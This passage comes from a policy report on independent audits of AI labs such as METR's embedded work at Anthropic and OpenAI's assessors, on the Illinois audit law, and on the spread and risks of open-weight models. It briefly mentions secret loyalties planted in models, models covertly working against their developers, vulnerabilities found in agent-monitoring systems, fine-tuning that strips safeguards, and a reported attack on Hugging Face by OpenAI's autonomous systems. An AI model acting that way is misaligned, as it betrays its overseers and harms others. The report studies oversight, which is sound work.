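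White-box access helps auditors look for a secret loyalty. In Marks and colleagues' auditing game, the only team that failed had neither the weights nor the training data. Access to records and staff may help even more, because whoever plants a loyalty has to change the training data or the weights, and colleagues may notice. But a chief executive who ordered the loyalty could also influence which records the auditor received.

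Black-box testers might never have noticed the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, but an auditor with access to Anthropic's deployment settings could have read about them there. Such an auditor could also find a rule that gave one customer a different model, which outsiders would be very unlikely to detect. However, a company can change these settings at any time.

Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and judged that fifteen already have a commercial basis. But these are ready only if whoever runs the model cooperates. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

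### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR are working in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic itself chose METR. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

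*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the main terms. METR's staff have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

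The fullest result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

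METR had started this work two months before the October announcement, and Anthropic had a broader right to redact it, covering any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR disclosed the removals and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

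Redaction mattered less in an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

METR's inside access also let it compare a public statement with a private one. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate at just under a factor of two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement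 wasn't false, but testing Claude could not have revealed how much uncertainty it left out.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". He made the promise after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders could not have caught that problem by testing the finished model, because it arose much earlier in development.

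On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. METR will set its own priorities within that run.
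- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the assessment in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It will see the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one such model.

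Transluce also negotiated some protections. It controls the rest of its report, and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee. But Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Transluce's six weeks were not due to start until early December, and Apollo's four months run into 2027, so neither could have reported its full results by then.

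Critics told NPR the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessments were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet.

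### Whether employees can speak freely

Interviews matter most for claims that auditors can't test on the model. If an executive wanted the model to have a secret loyalty, or wanted to keep an undisclosed database of conversations, an engineer might be the only person willing to tell the auditors.

OpenAI's rules make this difficult. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Assessors can ask for permission to speak to more people. Mowshowitz quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish anything based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

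It is reasonable to check claims before publication, since an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But requiring the company's confirmation is a poor safeguard when the employee is accusing the company. To check such an accusation, Apollo would need other evidence, and might have to ask OpenAI for access to it.

A dispute in October had already made contact with auditors a sensitive subject. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported OpenAI's October 9 announcement that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

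The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders don't have the evidence to say who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since an employee can reveal secrets improperly even to a legitimate evaluator. Either way, other employees may now be more reluctant to tell an assessor things their managers would rather keep private.

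### What Illinois will require

So far these arrangements are voluntary. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, will make Illinois the first US state to require an annual independent audit. The audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). They apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

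The developer hires the auditor, who must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. A summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft says the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain any failures. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

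A developer that fails to arrange the audit can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Even the larger fine is less than 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the law also exempts some related information from public records requests.

The law doesn't ask whether an AI system censors its answers, records its users or strengthens a company's hold on the market. It requires developers to write and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

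- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct amounting to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A company could pass the audit even if it saved every conversation and trained its model to praise the government. An auditor might examine a secret loyalty if it could lead the model to escape control and cause a disaster, but not if it only influenced what voters read. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, similar laws in California and New York also focus on the most severe harms.

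The voluntary assessments have much the same gap. The published plans of METR, Apollo and Transluce don't include checking for stored conversations, political censorship or different models for different customers. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is relevant to concentration, since a company whose AI accelerates its own research may pull further ahead of its rivals. Transluce's work on manipulation could also matter to ordinary users.

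Apollo's study tests whether models work against their developers' intentions, so it would also have trouble detecting the most worrying kind of loyalty, in which a model secretly serves the head of the company on his orders. That model would be carrying out his intentions. Assessors would need to ask whether employees, directors and users knew about those intentions and had agreed to them.

### Who can dismiss the auditor?

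METR and Transluce don't accept payment for these assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies have given it access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR otherwise relies on donations. Declining payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although an evaluator may still depend on companies for the access that makes its work valuable.

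Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as having a conflict of interest.

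METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a critical review of the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities.

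The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners over their findings, whereas Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR. Doing so would attract attention, which gives METR some protection, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back still has a reason to avoid the most damaging questions.

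Published standards would help readers compare audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest resembles the short tests with limited access that companies already allow. The highest requires continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, and is meant to be strong enough to support a treaty. A company that advertised an independent audit would then have to say which level it had reached. Transluce plans to document the conditions it works under using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

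A law could stop a company from dismissing its auditor, which standards alone wouldn't do. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would set up evaluations and let a new federal regulator block dangerous models. None of the three had become law by December 4, and they also focus mainly on safety.

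Government evaluators would have firmer authority than METR, but they would answer to one of the powers people worry about. An official who can inspect a company's servers for secret logs may also be able to read the logs it keeps openly. A government that wanted a model to favour its policies would have little reason to publish evidence that the model did so. Someone who distrusts both the company and the government would be better served if METR or a similar group could examine the same systems and publish its own report.

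## Do open models spread control of AI infrastructure?

Auditors can tell the public what a closed model does, but its owner still decides who may use it. Open-weight models let users switch away from closed ones. How much this helps depends on how good the open models are and who controls the chips, software and hosting needed to run them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. The gap is counted from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as the open-weight model on a broad index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

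The gap widens in the time between releases. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap grew by another 29 days over the following month because nobody published the weights of a better model.

Other groups use different tests and mostly get longer lags. The research group Epoch AI compares models on its own combined index. Mozilla used METR's data on the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, runs its own evaluations.

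| Source | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The best available, on average | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | The best available | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

In Mozilla's data, the length of tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that open models handle tasks shorter by a factor of 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>, or about 1.74. When the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one can handle tasks of about seven hours.

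Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That forecast is risky, because Epoch AI's estimate of open models' average lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to about four in May 2026.

The lag also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability and about seven in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. By contrast, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag in hacking than overall. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, roughly matched a closed model from December overall, but one from February on cyber tasks. The two groups tested different versions of GLM on different tests, so it's hard to say who is right.

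All these figures compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their real lead is probably longer.

For many purposes, it hardly matters that an open model is a few months behind the best closed one. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12 to comply with the US government's order, GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, became available only four days later. Customers who switched to it would have gone back about six months in general ability. That is tolerable for a business that answers customers' emails, but not for a researcher whose work depends on having the best model.

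Averages also hide some large differences. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Moonshot's Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on expert-graded professional work, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. In a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

### Price and share of use

Open models are usually cheaper than closed ones. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September scored three points below the best closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much.

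Low prices may not last. In August DeepSeek raised its price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price. But other companies can host the same weights and charge less, so DeepSeek's customers could keep using the model without paying the new price. If OpenAI raised its prices, its customers would have to pay more or switch to a different model.

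Much of the evidence on who uses open models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. In August, eight of its ten most-used models by token volume were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. A year earlier, closed models still had about 70% of token volume, according to a 2025 study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens described in ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*.

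These rankings cover only what Mozilla calls "routed traffic". They leave out people who use the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps, and businesses that buy directly from those apps' developers. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes it easy to compare prices, so they probably favour cheap models more than most people do.

The rankings miss a lot of open-model use too, including models that people run on their own machines and requests sent straight to hosting companies. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is twice the volume of OpenAI's programming interface at the end of March. The comparison leaves out the ChatGPT app, and the two figures are from different months.

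Estimates of open models' overall share of use conflict. In July Mozilla said that open models had roughly a third of real-world use and 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same report for 4% of revenue but only 20% of use. Closed models earn six times as much per token as open ones if the open share is 20%, and twelve times as much if it is a third. The lower share fits better with research for the Linux Foundation, reported by ITPro, which found that open models cost up to 84% less to run, making closed models up to about six times as expensive.

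Whichever figure is right, many customers pay far more to stay with a closed model. ITPro quotes one of the researchers, Frank Nagle, as saying that developers usually chose closed models "even when an open model both performs better and costs less".

### What users still depend on

Someone who leaves a closed service for an open model needs chips to run it. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 550 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Storing them requires at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory needed for the conversation. Smaller models need less memory but are less capable. Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the top.

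The chips usually come from Nvidia (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic are building their own chips to reduce their reliance on Nvidia, which few users of open models could do. So switching from a closed service to an open model can make someone more dependent on Nvidia.

Most people who can't afford the chips rent them from a cloud company or pay a host to run the model. Competition between hosts gives customers some protection, since they can take the same model elsewhere if one host raises its price or bans them. Competition protects them less against a government, which could order the few companies with large data centres to stop running a particular model.

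Users may also depend on the software, often called a *harness*, that connects a model to their files, tools and past conversations. Mozilla's July summary argues that the harness now matters more than the model, because it determines what an AI system can see, remember and do. A company that replaces Claude with Kimi but keeps the same harness still depends on that harness's supplier.

Finally, users depend on developers to release the next version openly. Meta became known for open models with Llama, but Epoch AI's data lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. Alibaba also made Qwen 3.6 Plus available only through an API.

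Raschka's figures give a rough idea of the size of this risk. If Moonshot and the other Chinese developers had published nothing since the spring, the best open model in December would have been Ergo, and the lag would have been about six months instead of three. If every developer stopped publishing, the gap would grow quickly. On Mozilla's trend for closed models, a year later the best closed model would handle tasks about eight times as long as the last open model could.

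Many of the leading open models come from China. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* says that Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama in February 2026 as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. China's State Council promotes open-weight releases as a way to spread Chinese AI and reduce dependence on closed American platforms. A change in that policy could cut off most of the supply of these models.

### Why fewer open models reach production

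Many developers who try open models do not yet rely on them. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey, run with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models ran them in a finished product or service, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

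Of the developers Mozilla counted, 27% named the cost of infrastructure; 26% named security, privacy or compliance; 24% named maintenance; and 23% named the difficulty of deployment. Only 17% said open models weren't good enough, so poor performance doesn't seem to be the main reason. People who had given up on open models named cost and compliance about as often as those still using them, but complained more about day-to-day operation.

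Among professional developers, the production rate for closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the rate for open models rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData infers that immature tools and hosting are holding open models back, since large companies have plenty of money and expertise.

Another possible explanation is that large companies choose closed models for the package vendors sell with them, which includes security certification and support. Business Standard (2026) reports a Mozilla finding that AI projects reached production 67% of the time with support from an established vendor and 33% of the time when organisations did everything themselves. Organisations that use vendors may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the support caused the gap.

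Under both explanations, many organisations seem to need someone else to run an open model for them. They can choose among several vendors, which is better than having only one, but they still have to trust the vendor they choose.

### Can openness entrench large companies?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023), and again in Nature in 2024, that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI. They accept that openness has benefits. But to train or run a large model, people also need computing power, data, labour and software tools, and a few companies control much of the supply.

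Those companies can also gain from openness. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, two free toolkits for building AI. When outsiders learn a company's toolkit, the company can adopt their improvements and hire people who already know its methods. A free model can attract customers to a company's paid cloud service. Companies can also call their products open when they lobby for lighter regulation. Widder, Whittaker and West conclude that talk of open AI often increases concentration.

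*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) provides the best evidence against a strong version of this argument, that releasing free models reliably entrenches the companies that release them. It analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI's share of downloads fell sharply, while independent developers, community groups and eventually Chinese companies gained. If the strong version were true, Google and Meta should have done better.

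The same study also found signs of new concentration around Qwen and DeepSeek, and less disclosure of training data. Downloads are an imperfect measure of power, since a hobbyist's download counts as much as one that a bank uses to serve millions of customers. Download counts also don't show who owns the computers, which is central to Widder, Whittaker and West's argument.

Cloutier and colleagues describe fears that cheap open models will turn AI models into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic. But cheap models make chips more valuable, because demand for a product tends to rise when something people use with it gets cheaper. Fortune notes that a strong open ecosystem gives customers alternatives to the closed laboratories while keeping more of the market tied to Nvidia's hardware, and that Nvidia has invested tens of billions of dollars in its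 own open models.

Openness has weakened the leading model developers and probably strengthened the leading chipmaker, Nvidia. A company that only sells chips can decide who gets them, but it normally can't read what users type or change the replies. Dependence on Nvidia is therefore a smaller problem than dependence on OpenAI for people worried about surveillance and censorship, though it may be no improvement for people worried about exclusion.

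### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia is trying to buy Hugging Face, the main place where people get open models. Its chief executive announced the $12,930,300,000 agreement on September 3, 2026 (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining staff, according to 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, who share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets.

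Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to the whole industry. He said it would accept models from every developer, support rival clouds and chips, and let people build on it and deploy models through it without Nvidia hardware. He also co-wrote an open letter that summer in favour of open weights.

Nvidia could keep these promises and still favour itself. It could list its own chips first, make new features work best on them, or display its own models prominently in search results. It could also use Hugging Face's records to see which companies were adopting which models and which rival chips were gaining customers. There is no evidence that Nvidia plans any of this, but the announcement doesn't rule it out or specify how long the promises last.

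On October 28 Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia's Hugging Face deal would let the company "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) adds that Nvidia was also discussing a takeover of, or a larger investment in, Reflection AI, which makes open models. If Nvidia took over both companies, it would own a developer of open models and the site that distributes them, as well as making the chips that run them.

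The questions are part of a longer investigation into Nvidia that began under President Biden. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials are also looking into whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. They are reviewing Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD too, which makes open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep that software open as well.

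SchedMD's users are better protected than Hugging Face's because they could copy the existing scheduling code and maintain it themselves if Nvidia broke its promise about the software. Much of Hugging Face's value lies in its storage, accounts and large community, which nobody can copy in the same way.

But Hugging Face is easier to replace than Nvidia's chips, because anyone can put popular weights on another site and users can compare hashes to check that the files are the same. Alibaba already runs a rival site, ModelScope. A rival would still have to persuade millions of developers to move.

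MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that the neutrality promise will become the central issue in the antitrust reviews. Regulators could make it a binding condition of the sale, with an outside monitor and penalties. That would be much stronger than a promise in a blog post, but a monitor could more easily spot a ban on rival chips than a subtle preference in search rankings.

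As of October 29, the Justice Department had not publicly challenged the deal or issued a "second request", the demand for information that starts an in-depth merger review. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve it.

### Public computing and other remedies

Governments can reduce dependence on a few companies by paying for computers. The Swiss consortium behind Apertus trained the model on public supercomputers, and Mozilla reports that the European Union, Canada and India are also investing public money in open AI.

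Renting 10,000 chips for a year would cost about $175 million at the $2 an hour used earlier to price a repeat of Apertus's training. At the same sustained speed as before, they could do about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time. Epoch AI's speculative estimates are 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for GPT-5 and 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Grok 4, both released in 2025. A public cluster of this size could therefore train a model on the scale of GPT-5 in about six months, but would need almost four years for one on the scale of Grok 4.

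Public projects can be useful without matching frontier models. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A research commons like the one Konwinski proposes could likewise work on questions that companies neglect.

The production survey suggests that governments should also pay for hosting and maintenance. A school or clinic that can't run Apertus gains little from being able to download it. But a government that hosts a model for the public can record conversations and censor answers just as a company can. A public host would need to provide the same evidence about its servers that people should demand from Apple or Google, and users should be free to run the model elsewhere.

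Interoperability rules would make it easier to switch providers. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor. Many hosts of open models already accept requests in the same format, so a programmer can sometimes change hosts by editing one web address. It is much harder to move an agent's memory, permissions and software connections. Rules covering these transfers would help users more than another standard for sending prompts, although a company could legitimately object to some transfers on security grounds.

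Rules can do less about chips, because opening up Nvidia's programming interface would not create more factories.

A more radical proposal is to train models on computers scattered across many sites, so that nobody needs a giant data centre. The main difficulty is communication, because in ordinary training the chips exchange updates after every step. For a model with 10 billion weights at 16 bits each, one full set of updates is 20 gigabytes, which would take 160 seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains separately for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results.

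The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, roughly a hundredth of the number used to train the larger Apertus model.

Even if the method works at a much larger scale, the people who choose the data and write the training code will still largely determine how the model behaves. Most contributors would also use Nvidia chips.

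## What are the risks of releasing powerful models to everyone?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer shut people out, read their questions or change the model they rely on, but it also can't stop them from using the model to break into a hospital's computers. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, block dangerous ones, ban customers and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are out, because people can copy the files and run them on private machines. A developer that keeps its model closed can still release the weights later.

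### Why safeguards don't last

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train a model further and weaken those refusals. Perplexity used further training to make DeepSeek's R1 discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors. The same general method can make a model discuss things that its developer had good reason to withhold, and it's hard to see how a developer could prevent that while still allowing changes like Perplexity's.

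Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small amount of retraining can undo safety training. Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model have tended only to hide it. People can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while retraining it for a harmless purpose. A separate filter that screens messages offers little protection, since whoever runs the model can leave the filter out.

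Most people who misuse an open model won't need to know how to retrain one, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and post the altered version for everyone else. The largest models still need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect that mainly groups with plenty of money and expertise will misuse them.

The most durable safeguard so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never had, and models trained on filtered data have resisted later tampering much better than models whose safeguards were added after training. But a user can still give the model the missing information from another source, and researchers don't yet know exactly which texts produce which abilities.

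### How dangerous are today's open models?

The best public evidence is about hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.AI, did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, including one that requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on that network as a closed model from November 2025. AISI therefore estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

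Open models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. The networks had no defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

The estimate covers a period before April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI declined to predict when open models would match them. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the best open model at hacking but still far behind the leading American ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with attacks.

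Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders have some time to find and repair weaknesses with a closed model before criminals have an equally capable model with no safeguards. A few months may be enough to fix a web browser, but probably not to fix thousands of old machines in a hospital.

### When a government runs the model

Governments as well as criminals can benefit when no provider is watching. A police force can download an open model and use it to read everyone's email and other intercepted messages, sort citizens by their opinions and write reports on those it considers troublesome. It doesn't have to ask a supplier, and the developer won't know. This could be the same model that Gladstein's dissident runs offline to keep her questions private.

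Judging by AISI's cost figures, this could be cheap. If 10 million people each write 1,000 tokens of messages a day, they produce 10 billion tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro processed 100 million tokens for $1.19, so reading all the messages would cost about $120 a day at the same rate. That rate is probably too low, because the model reread a lot of the same text in AISI's tests, which costs less than reading new text. Even at 20 times that price, the government would pay only about $2,400 a day.

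Open models also make propaganda easier to disguise. Companies that run models for customers can put hidden marks in the output that identify it as AI-generated. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run open models can remove these marks or never add them. A ministry could fill a website with comments from invented citizens, and the site's operators could not reliably identify the comments as fake.

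How much open weights help a government depends on what it could do without them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *Our position on open-weights models* that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret for its army and security services. If so, it doesn't matter whether anyone publishes weights. This is a good point about China, which has several strong laboratories, but not about a small dictatorship that has none and would otherwise depend on a foreign supplier. It's unclear how many governments already use open models for repression, partly because developers can't see what people do with them.

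### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute in 2026 tested how much a provider's ability to refuse protects people. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts, which are mostly undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and that autumn it told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons by itself, and that existing laws weren't written for the amount of surveillance AI would make possible.

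On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business.

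Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. On August 27 the court in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism without giving it a proper chance to respond. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The judges split two to one. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), that ruling supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

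Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case.

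### How much a provider's refusal is worth

The dispute suggests that closed models protect less against governments than their defenders might hope. Anthropic could refuse to permit a use, but the court found that it had no technical means of enforcing its limits on the military and could not directly see how the department used Claude. If the department had broken its promise about surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out.

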